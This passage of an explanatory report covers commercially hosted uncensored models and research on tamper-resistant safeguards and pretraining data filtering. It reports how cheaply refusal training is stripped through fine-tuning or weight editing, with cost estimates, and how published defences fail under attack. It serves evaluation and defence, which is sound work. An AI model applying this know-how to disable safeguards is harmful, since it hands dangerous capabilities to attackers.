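Around the start of September 2026, a Palo Alto startup launched a more ambitious product. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company, founded the year before, had altered GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released a month earlier. The company says it found and removed the mechanisms behind the model's refusals and changed nothing else. It didn't need to collect cooperative examples or train a capable model of its own. Customers use the altered model through a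 web browser or a programming interface.

The company advertises the model for offensive cybersecurity, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents. According to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the company's founders wants defenders to be able to imitate attackers so that they can work as fast. There is real demand for such models. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused many legitimate requests from defenders, and Gizmodo notes that after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, customers complained about harmless requests being declined.

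A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the service's models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and customers can add their own restrictions. But SC Media reported that the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Without them, the company can't tell defenders from attackers, and the argument about helping defenders depends on that distinction.

Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares models of this kind to sociopaths and predicts that people will use them to do harm. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen expects a grey market of companies selling stripped versions of other developers' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Some security firms find such services useful for advanced red-teaming, while others would rather train existing models further for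 their own purposes, which does require data.

The danger of an uncensored model depends largely on the model it is built from. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request.

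Hosting also lets people use models that are too large for their own hardware. The Combating Terrorism Center had pointed out in July that the size of the largest open models protects the public only until somebody with enough equipment offers a version without safeguards online. It imagined such a service operating from a permissive jurisdiction. The California company did not need to seek one out, because no federal rule requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

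A hosted service is easier to control than a downloadable file because the company running it can see requests and block customers, though it may choose not to use these powers.

### Why downloads are not users

Download counts don't reliably show how many people use a model, because a single download can represent no users or thousands. If a hobbyist starts a new cloud computer every day for a month and downloads the same model each time, Hugging Face may count 30 downloads for one person. A company that downloads the model once and serves it to 10,000 customers adds one download.

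Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, notes that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the counts, especially for small models. Large deployments and cloud services have the opposite effect because they can work from a stored copy. The commercial service based on GLM-5.3, for example, could attract many customers without noticeably increasing any download count for uncensored models.

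The counts also omit copies from other sites, and Hugging Face publishes no figures for individual users, so neither Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads nor the toolmaker's 13 million can be converted into a number of people. Download counts are somewhat better for comparing models, since *The ATOM Report* found that they correlate strongly with the other usage data available. That finding concerns open models in general, though, and people may use uncensored ones differently.

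Outsiders also have trouble following downloads over time. Sokhansanj could obtain each repository's total downloads for the past month and since it began, but neither figure gives a month-by-month history. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reconstructed weekly downloads from Hugging Face's internal logs, though only for models that were still public when the data were collected. With such logs, researchers could check whether use of uncensored models rises after the release of a new base model, tool or dataset.

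### Why the counts don't form a series

Stokel-Walker wrote in November that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July under three labels for missing safeguards. That is about 500 more than NPR's figure from May 2026, but NPR's figure covered only directly edited models, while the July figure also included models described as uncensored by any method. The number of directly edited models could therefore have risen or fallen between May and July.

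The other counts differ at least as much:

| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public | 2024 | Models listed as directly edited | About 600 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models classified through their cards, parents and datasets, including base models | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories matching a list of keywords, including role-play | 8,608 |
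| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models listed as directly edited | Over 6,000 |
| The Irish Times | 2026 | Models made with one tool, by its developer's account | Over 3,500 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models under three labels | Over 6,500 |

The three broadest counts, made within a year, were 11,598, then 8,608, then 6,500, but they used different methods, and nothing suggests that the number of models fell. Lin and colleagues included ordinary base models and found models whose cards contained none of the usual words. Sokhansanj used many more search terms than the three labels behind the July figure.

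Labels also change over time. The common name for direct weight editing hardly existed before 2024, so a search for it will find few early models, even if many had their refusals removed. Makers who once wrote "uncensored" may now prefer the newer term, which would raise its count without any new kind of model appearing. This could explain some of the tenfold increase, but the large number of models attributed to a single recent tool suggests that most of it is real.

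Sokhansanj published his code and designed it to run continuously. Repeating his search with the same rules every few months would give a usable time series, particularly if someone separated compressed copies from originals and recorded the release dates of both datasets and base models.

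## The TamperBench comparison of safeguards under further training

Uncensored models inherit most of their ability from their base models, so developers of base models could limit the harm by making refusals harder to remove. This is the goal of research on tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model's weights. Ordinary refusal training has very little tamper resistance, since a hundred examples or fewer can undo it.

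A strong enough defence would also make the supply of training data matter more. If ending a model's refusals took 100,000 cooperative examples instead of 100, good examples would become scarce, and withdrawing a public dataset could make refusals significantly harder to remove.

### What a safeguard has to survive

Someone who alters a model usually wants it to answer harmful requests and to remain useful. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sorted fifteen recent defences by which of these aims each is meant to block. Twelve are mainly designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let it learn but are designed to make its general ability collapse as it does.

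The defence also has to leave the released model useful. Overwriting the weights with random numbers would prevent all misuse, but the model would no longer work.

A safeguard can be useful without surviving unlimited effort. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an adversary won't spend a large fraction of what the model cost to train, because anyone with that much computing power could train a model without safeguards. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the ratings for household safes. One rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The safe is still breakable, but the buyer knows what it can resist, and many burglars will give up. A defence that raised the price of removing refusals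 from a few dollars to $10,000 could be similarly useful.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, for tampering attack resistance. They first add an ordinary safeguard to a model. Then they repeatedly simulate an attacker who trains the model further, measure how dangerous the attacked version has become, and adjust the original weights so that the next attack achieves less. In simplified form, the method looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

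$$\lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{danger}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over different attacks. The first penalty, $L_{\text{danger}}$, is high if the attacked model has become dangerous. The second, $L_{\text{useful}}$, is high if the unattacked model has lost ordinary abilities. The two values of $\lambda$ set the balance between them. Unlike ordinary refusal training, which is based only on the model's current behavior, the first term is based on how the model would behave after tampering.

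The choice of danger penalty was important. In one version, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model when the simulated attacker predicted dangerous text badly. The model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the text, which eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulation.

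TAR's developers mainly used it to suppress knowledge in Llama 3 8B. They tested it with multiple-choice questions on expert subjects related to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. In biosecurity, they ran 26 attacks with different data, amounts of training and training methods. Most lasted 500 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), while the attacks simulated during TAR's training had lasted 64. They ran 24 attacks in each of the other two subjects.

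| Subject | Unprotected model | Protected model before attacks | Protected model after attacks, average | General knowledge lost to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

After the same biosecurity attacks, models protected by four other methods scored 61–66%, so they had recovered most of what the defences had suppressed.

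TAR had impressive results in limiting the model's capabilities but did much less to protect its refusals, which were still easy to remove. After five kinds of further training, jailbreak prompts worked on the protected model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama. The defence also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged the loss of general ability. They also found that protection was uneven against some training methods and settings that the simulated attacks hadn't covered. They expected later work to fix this easily.

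### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues examined the protected biosecurity model that Tamirisa's team had published. At the time, the team claimed the model resisted 28 adversaries and up to 5,000 steps of training. In its revised paper, the team lists 26 adversaries and claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run for each attack passed 60%, close to the unprotected model's accuracy. The published results were within the range of the new ones, so there is no reason to suspect misreporting. But an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again, and a single run doesn't show how often retrying would work.

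The average over 28 adversaries was misleading too. Twenty of them were variations of the same approach on the same data. Only two used a training method that both teams had found could defeat the defence, so it had little influence on the average. Suppose those two attacks restored accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 28%. The average would be

$$\frac{2 \times 70 + 26 \times 28}{28} = 31\%$$

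That looks like a success, although anyone who chose the right method would get everything back.

The safeguard also hadn't removed the model's knowledge of biology. When Qi and colleagues trained the model on material that shouldn't have contained the suppressed knowledge, it recovered most of its accuracy. The new data couldn't have taught it the answers, so they must still have been in the weights. Someone who wants to undo this kind of safeguard therefore doesn't need expert data. An earlier version of the protected model scored above 45% without further training, once the evaluators put the questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers.

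Tamirisa's team then released a version without that flaw, but it often produced gibberish in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. It also answered other kinds of harmful request more often, with harmful answers on one benchmark rising from 4.3% to 18.8%. The extra training had apparently damaged the model's original refusals, much as training on harmless data can.

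### How TamperBench works

Qi and colleagues tested only two defences. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues published the first broad comparison, *TAMPERBENCH*, in February 2026. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families under nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including TAR, and for these the researchers used the weights that each defence's inventors had published. Two of the nine kinds of tampering imitate accidents, where someone trains a model on harmless text, and the other seven are deliberate.

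For all but one kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, which comes to 6,720 attempts. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1, and usefulness with 560 questions from a hard multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. From each set of 40, they kept the most harmful result in which the exam score had fallen by no more than a tenth, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%.

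The limit excludes models that lost their abilities along with their refusals. Without it, the version of Qwen3 8B selected as most harmful after one kind of tampering would be one that scored 18% on the exam, down from 59%.

Picking the best of 40 attempts inflates the scores a little, because some of the top results are lucky. That is reasonable in a security test, since an attacker can also keep the luckiest attempt. The limit on lost ability makes the test harder for attackers, but it only compares each altered model with the same model before tampering. If a defence has already ruined the model's exam score, an altered version can stay within the limit with almost no ability.

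### Results by model family

All 21 models failed, each reaching a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering within the limit on lost ability. The unprotected models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90 in the worst case, and still averaged 0.82–0.85 across the deliberate kinds of tampering.

The developer's own later training helped in some model families but not in others. Qwen3 models that had received this training were slightly harder to corrupt than their base models. The trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.76 after deliberate tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base model. It refused a little more often, and its harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

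Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern, most clearly in the smallest model. The 8-billion-parameter chat model and its base model refused equally often after tampering, but the chat model gave slightly better answers. Training a model to follow instructions well seems to make it more useful to whoever removes its refusals. Mistral's chat model already scored 0.64 before tampering, so it had few refusals to remove, and it reached 0.90 afterward.

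Small models looked safer because they gave worse answers. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, where lower is safer, but they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests).

Larger models were not better protected either. In a shorter test, Hossain and colleagues trained two larger models on 64 harmful examples. Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, both higher than the smaller models in their families under the same kind of tampering. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the number of examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores only slightly, from around 0.63 to around 0.70.

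The five added defences made little difference. One of them, contrastive representation learning, groups a model's internal responses to harmful requests to stop it from answering them in detail. It averaged 0.85 after deliberate tampering, the same as the unprotected model. TAR did best, lowering the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only 18% on the exam before tampering, compared with about 45% for the unprotected Llama. It often left out the letter of its chosen option, but more lenient grading that allowed for this raised its score only to 24%.

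Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and added each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of them reduced Llama's exam score to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and average harmfulness after deliberate tampering was still at least 0.70.

This second comparison is less conclusive than the first. The researchers mostly used the settings from each defence's original paper, which may not suit other models, and shortened the training for one defence because the full length ruined the model. They found no benefit from another defence even when they ran its inventors' own code. Some of the failures may therefore come from how the researchers implemented the defences, but that can't explain the failures of the five models whose weights the inventors had released.

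Hossain says in the University of Waterloo's announcement of the findings, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, that today's defences can't guarantee a public model will stay safe once anyone can modify it. The results support him, but "leading" overstates how advanced the tested models are. Most have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest open models of 2026 are hundreds of times larger. The study also covers only safeguards based on refusals. Removing dangerous material before a model's first training, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), is a different kind of protection that needs its own tests.

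### Why earlier results disagreed

According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, inventors of defences often claim in their papers that these resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but even the best defences last only several hundred when outsiders test them.

This is partly because each team chose its own attacks, budgets and measures. Hossain and colleagues compared the papers behind four well-known defences and found that none of three common safety measures appeared in more than one paper. Some teams also assumed a weaker attacker, such as a customer who slips a few harmful examples into otherwise ordinary data.

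Hossain and colleagues tested how much this matters by tuning two defences against a weak attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. They then tested the protected models against the full-strength attack.

| Defence | Model | Harmfulness after weak attack, before tuning | Harmfulness after weak attack, tuned | Harmfulness after strong attack |
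|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3 8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster | Llama 3 8B base | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| A version of TAR | Llama 3 8B chat | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

Booster trains a model so that one simulated step of harmful training has little effect. On Qwen3, it gave almost complete protection against the weak attack and almost none against the strong one, which used more harmful data and longer training. Reporting only the first result would therefore overstate Booster's protection.

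The choice of grader can have a similar effect. StrongREJECT also has a version that uses a small model trained for the task. With that version, TAR reduced average harmfulness after deliberate tampering from 0.76 to 0.41. With the usual version, the worst case fell only from 0.88 to 0.76. A developer would advertise the first result, but the second is a better measure of what a determined attacker can get.

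Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defences survive when an attacker keeps training the model. They trained protected versions of four models on the same 9,000 harmful examples three times over and measured harmfulness along the way. Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. In one set of runs on Llama 3.1, the six protected models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished at 0.528.

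In one exception, a defence on Zephyr, an older 7-billion-parameter model, kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defence had substantially lowered the model's average score on general tests even before the attack, to 42.5% compared with 66.4% for the unprotected version. Each run also used a single random seed, and Qi and colleagues had shown that a few repeats can overturn a result like this.

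### What a developer should report

These failures suggest what a claim of tamper resistance should include:

- **Several amounts of data and training.** A single budget can't show where protection ends. Zloczower and colleagues recommend a check that Carlini and colleagues proposed for attacks on machine learning in general: plot the attack's success against its effort, and make sure that doubling the effort doesn't increase it.
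- **A wide range of adversaries.** Some should use methods the defence never met in its own training, and some should exploit knowledge of how the defence works. The developer should list what wasn't tested.
- **Repeated runs, with the worst result as well as the average.** Near-identical attacks shouldn't count as independent tests.
- **Usefulness at three points.** These are before the defence, after it, and after the attack. One exam isn't enough, because a model can keep most of its general knowledge and still lose nearly all its mathematics.
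- **An unprotected model under the same attacks.** Without one, it's impossible to tell a strong defence from a weak attack.

TamperBench doesn't meet all of these itself. Its main comparison always uses 1,350 training examples, so it can't show how much data an attacker would need to collect to overcome each defence. Its nine kinds of tampering also don't include direct weight editing, which by May 2026 was the most common way to make uncensored models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, makes a related criticism of the whole field. It argues that resistance to harmful training is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves may be able to get past its safeguards without any training.

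*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported tests of harmful further training before release. Hossain wants governments that buy AI for public services to base their choices on more rigorous evidence, which would give developers a commercial reason to produce it.

### Whether higher costs deter anyone

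Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't need to stop experts. If removing refusals takes more time, money or skill, casual users may not bother. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences they broke may still make attacks harder for some people.

The reply works best for people who don't want to remove refusals. A company that trains a model on its own documents won't try 40 combinations of settings to find one that breaks the safeguard. In TamperBench, contrastive representation learning lowered average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after harmless training. The benefit is modest but reaches many ordinary users, and this defence barely affected the model's exam score.

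For people who do want an uncensored model, current defences add little to the cost. In most of the protected runs by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, at about the same point as in the unprotected models. Even the full three passes are cheap. Suppose each example is 300 tokens long (a token is a word or word fragment) and training takes about six calculations per weight per token. An 8-billion-parameter model then needs

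$$27{,}000 \times 300 \times 6 \times 8 \text{ billion} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{17} \text{ calculations}$$

A data-centre chip that performs 100 trillion useful calculations a second would finish the run in a little over an hour. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $2, and trying 40 combinations of settings would cost about $90. A defence that made each run a hundred times longer would raise the price of one run to around $200. That might deter a merely curious person, but not a company planning to sell access to the resulting model.

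The extra effort is also mostly computing time. Zloczower and colleagues reused the same examples on every pass, so their attacker needed longer training but no new data. They didn't test whether any defence increases the number of different examples an attacker needs, which would make cooperative examples scarce.

The comparison with safes also fails here because a burglar has to open each safe separately, whereas anyone can use a single uploaded copy of an uncensored model. To deter casual users, a defence would therefore have to stop or discourage every skilled person willing to share such a model, including those who edit weights directly.

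## The Deep Ignorance experiment on filtering pretraining data

Safeguards added after pretraining fail partly because the dangerous knowledge stays in the model's weights. With pretraining data filtering, developers try to keep that knowledge out by removing documents on a dangerous subject before they first train the model. If this works, removing the model's refusals achieves little, because the model still knows almost nothing about the subject. Someone who wanted the capability would have to teach the model the subject, which takes far more data than removing refusals does.

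The non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the filtering of pretraining data in *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from August 2025. They trained several versions of one model from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with certain biology removed, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology.

### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.6% of the web documents, stay in the training data without further checks. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text, can then estimate how likely each remaining document is to cover the unwanted subject. The filter removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

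The keyword list flagged 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but around half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. False alarms seem to be much more common on ordinary web pages. The list flagged 8.42% of the web documents. In one version of the filter, the classifier then removed only the flagged documents it rated more than 50% likely to be relevant. That version removed 0.94% of the web documents, about a ninth of those flagged.

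For the main experiments, the researchers preferred removing too much over removing too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the keyword list flagged, about 35 million of 410 million web documents. Their weak filter did the same for most of the training but used the classifier in the last part, where science makes up more of the text. Even there, it removed a flagged document if the classifier's estimated probability was at least about 1%.

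Using both filtering stages throughout took 0.83% as many calculations as training one model but about 18% as much chip time, perhaps because the chips were often waiting for text during filtering. The filtering ran for about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600 chip-hours on the same kind of chip. But a developer needs to filter a collection only once and can then train several models on it.

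### What the filtered models knew

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once. None of the models compared below had refusal training, so a low score reflects missing knowledge rather than refusal.

The researchers measured that knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on harmless subjects close to dangerous ones, such as general laboratory techniques in virology. The test has a serious flaw, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also used a second version with 1,076 questions, where the model isn't shown the options and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. Random guessing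 scores 25% on both versions.

| Filter | Web documents removed | Documents removed in the last part of training | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. They may have found further tricks in the questions, or worked out some answers from the general biology that remained in their training data. Unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain their lower scores, because training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents improved both by about two points and left the gap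 unchanged.

Deep Ignorance found no loss in unrelated skills. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, but the average over four general tests fell by only half a point. With the weak filter, that average rose by almost two points.

The unfiltered model also lacked expert-level knowledge. Its developers trained it only until it scored above 50% on the original, flawed test, and it scored 8–12 points higher than the filtered models on the two better versions. In this experiment, restoring the missing knowledge means closing that gap, which falls far short of enabling a model to give expert help.

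### Ten thousand steps of further training

The researchers then attacked the models by training them twice on 24,453 published papers about the filtered subjects. This came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. For comparison, they had protected some unfiltered models with circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Defences of that kind usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack better in all but one comparison, and the researchers put the improvement at more than tenfold.

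"Up to 10,000 steps" describes the length of the test and doesn't mean that the models could resist further training indefinitely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance. On that reading, undoing the filter takes an estimated 305 million tokens of training.

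Training on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Unrelated text can revive knowledge that is still in the weights, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that training on unrelated text also restored the biology knowledge that TAR had suppressed.

Removing a model's refusals takes much less data. Dombrowski and colleagues removed them with 51 examples, and 100 were enough in other experiments. If each example is 300 tokens long, 100 examples total 30,000 tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the 305 million used against the filter.

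The two amounts of data teach different things, so that ratio doesn't mean a filter is 10,000 times stronger than refusal training. A hundred examples change one general habit, and they probably repeat one another as much as the refusals that Zhang, He and colleagues studied. But a model trained on a paper about one virus learns little about the next one, so the amount of data needed to teach facts grows with how much someone wants the model to know. A person interested in one narrow topic might need far fewer than 24,453 papers, while someone who wanted expert help across the whole field would probably need more, along with a better model.

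### The price in computing and in data

The computing is cheap. With the same rule of six calculations per weight per token that gave about $2 for a run of harmful training, one run against a filtered model needs

$$6 \times 6.9 \text{ billion} \times 305 \text{ million} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19} \text{ calculations}$$

On the same assumptions about speed and price, this takes one chip about 35 hours and costs $70. Maiwald and colleagues used the reported machine time instead and got about $50. Filtering therefore raises the computing cost at least 25-fold, but from a very low level. *Deep Ignorance* points out that anyone who can manage 100 steps of training can almost certainly manage several thousand.

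The researchers expect the data to be the harder part of such an attack. They suggest that gathering good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. The papers they used belong to a larger set of tests and training material that cost over $200,000 to make. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of the papers alone, since it also covers the test questions and material on other subjects. The papers had already been published. Truly dangerous material might be harder to find, and a novice might not recognise it. The researchers did not release the documents that their filter had removed.

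This is the best case so far for treating data as a constraint, and it concerns capability. Someone who wants to restore a filtered subject needs a large collection of relevant text, and the quality of that text probably matters. How much it matters is unknown, because *Deep Ignorance* didn't compare the collection used in its attack with a smaller or worse one.

### Why other estimates are thousands of times lower

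*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Its largest filtered model, with about 1 billion parameters, caught up with an unfiltered one after further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers. That is about 3,000 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*, and equals about 16 papers of the length used there.

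Sixteen papers were enough to close the gap partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical paper. A model can improve at this by picking up common terms and the usual structure of an abstract, without learning which drug treats which disease. The unfiltered model was also small, so there was less to catch up on, and the researchers chose the training settings that closed the gap with the fewest tokens. The choice of measure probably matters most, although no experiment has separated these factors.

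Both numbers are useful if readers don't confuse them. Text prediction is a sensitive test for comparing defences, but it is a poor guide to how much data an attacker would need to get correct answers. Exam questions are a better guide, and long practical tasks would be better still, but none of these studies used such tasks.

Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to know whether a developer could do more than leave documents out. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. Catching up then took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. General ability hardly declined, though the model got somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep. Every method they tested eventually failed.

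*Deep Ignorance* also tried to go beyond filtering by having a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and adding the results to the training data, but this didn't work. The models were at most slightly slower to learn the subject than with filtering alone, and they often scored higher on the biology questions. The paper suggests that even false biology may have made the models familiar enough with the topic to guess better.

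### When the missing data is easy to find

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models, for which data isn't scarce. These models work much like text models but learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. The largest filtered model became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but stayed about as good on other proteins.

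Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery cost $47–79 in computing. The sequences come from a standard scientific database and need no expert to write or interpret them, so computing was almost the only expense in this case.

The filter also worked unevenly. One family of viruses accounted for most of the drop in performance, while performance on some others barely changed, perhaps because the model could infer what it needed from proteins that remained in the data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports something similar for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Without any further training of Evo 2, a simple statistical readout of its internal states predicted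 the effects of viral mutations about as well as a model trained without filtering. Removing the documents or sequences on a subject therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns nothing about it.

### Knowledge supplied from outside

A model can also use knowledge it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 biology questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well because filtering had not impaired their ability to read. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the passage, and filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone.

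But the combination also failed when the researchers first trained the models further on biology and then supplied the passage. No model they tested withstood this, whatever defences it had.

The researchers argue that the weakness matters less than it seems to, because a person who can find the right passage could simply read it. That is convincing for a small model that repeats what it is given, but less so for one that can search by itself, combine a dozen sources and explain the result to a beginner. The more of this work a model can do, the less it matters which facts are stored in its weights. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology, it trained the model to browse better, because its earlier work had shown that browsing considerably raises scores on biology tests.

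### Facts, attitudes and style

Filtering seems to work for facts but not for attitudes or styles. *Deep Ignorance* cites two studies in which researchers removed abusive and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data and then gave the models safety training. Some of the filtered models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. The paper also reports tests on models from one of these studies, in which the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant to further training.

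The Deep Ignorance results suggest that a developer can remove nearly all precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, but that an insult needs only ordinary words and a sense of what hurts people. Both are spread across novels, news reports and forum posts, and a model without them would be of little use. A model may also have to recognise abuse to avoid it.

However, a model doesn't seem to need detailed knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from models' training data, either by deleting whole documents or by deleting only the medical words and phrases, and then taught the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with only the words and phrases deleted refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal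 training, and it didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with whole documents deleted refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think word-level filtering worked better because the model only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. This wouldn't help a model refuse questions about abuse, since the words they use are familiar.

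Filtering would therefore do little about the most common uses of uncensored models, such as sexual role-play. It is also hard to apply to cybersecurity, because breaking into software uses much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, warn that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap this much.

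### Does filtering hold up in larger models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. Experiments in 2026 give some reason to expect filtering to work better in larger models, but those experiments all used models smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, a model trained with whole documents removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. When individual words and phrases were removed instead, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. Both effects grew with the size of the model.

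Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language as the removed subjects. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on those subjects and stayed small on everything else. They attribute this to small models mostly learning general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger models also learn details found only in the removed documents. They caution that nobody has verified the trend for the largest models.

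It is less clear whether larger filtered models are also harder to retrain. Roland and colleagues found that they were, but gave the attacker only about half a million tokens at every model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed relatively more. These last two results may differ because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount.

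The studies also disagree about how much better filtering is than removing knowledge after training. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a common unlearning method, which disrupts how a trained model internally handles a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovering the knowledge took only 1.5 times as many tokens after filtering out whole documents as after unlearning, compared with more than ten times as many in *Deep Ignorance*. When words and phrases were filtered out instead, recovery took 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning. Like Glarou and Jaggi, they measured how well models predicted medical text, which probably makes recovery look easier than it is.

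### Half the biology data in gpt-oss

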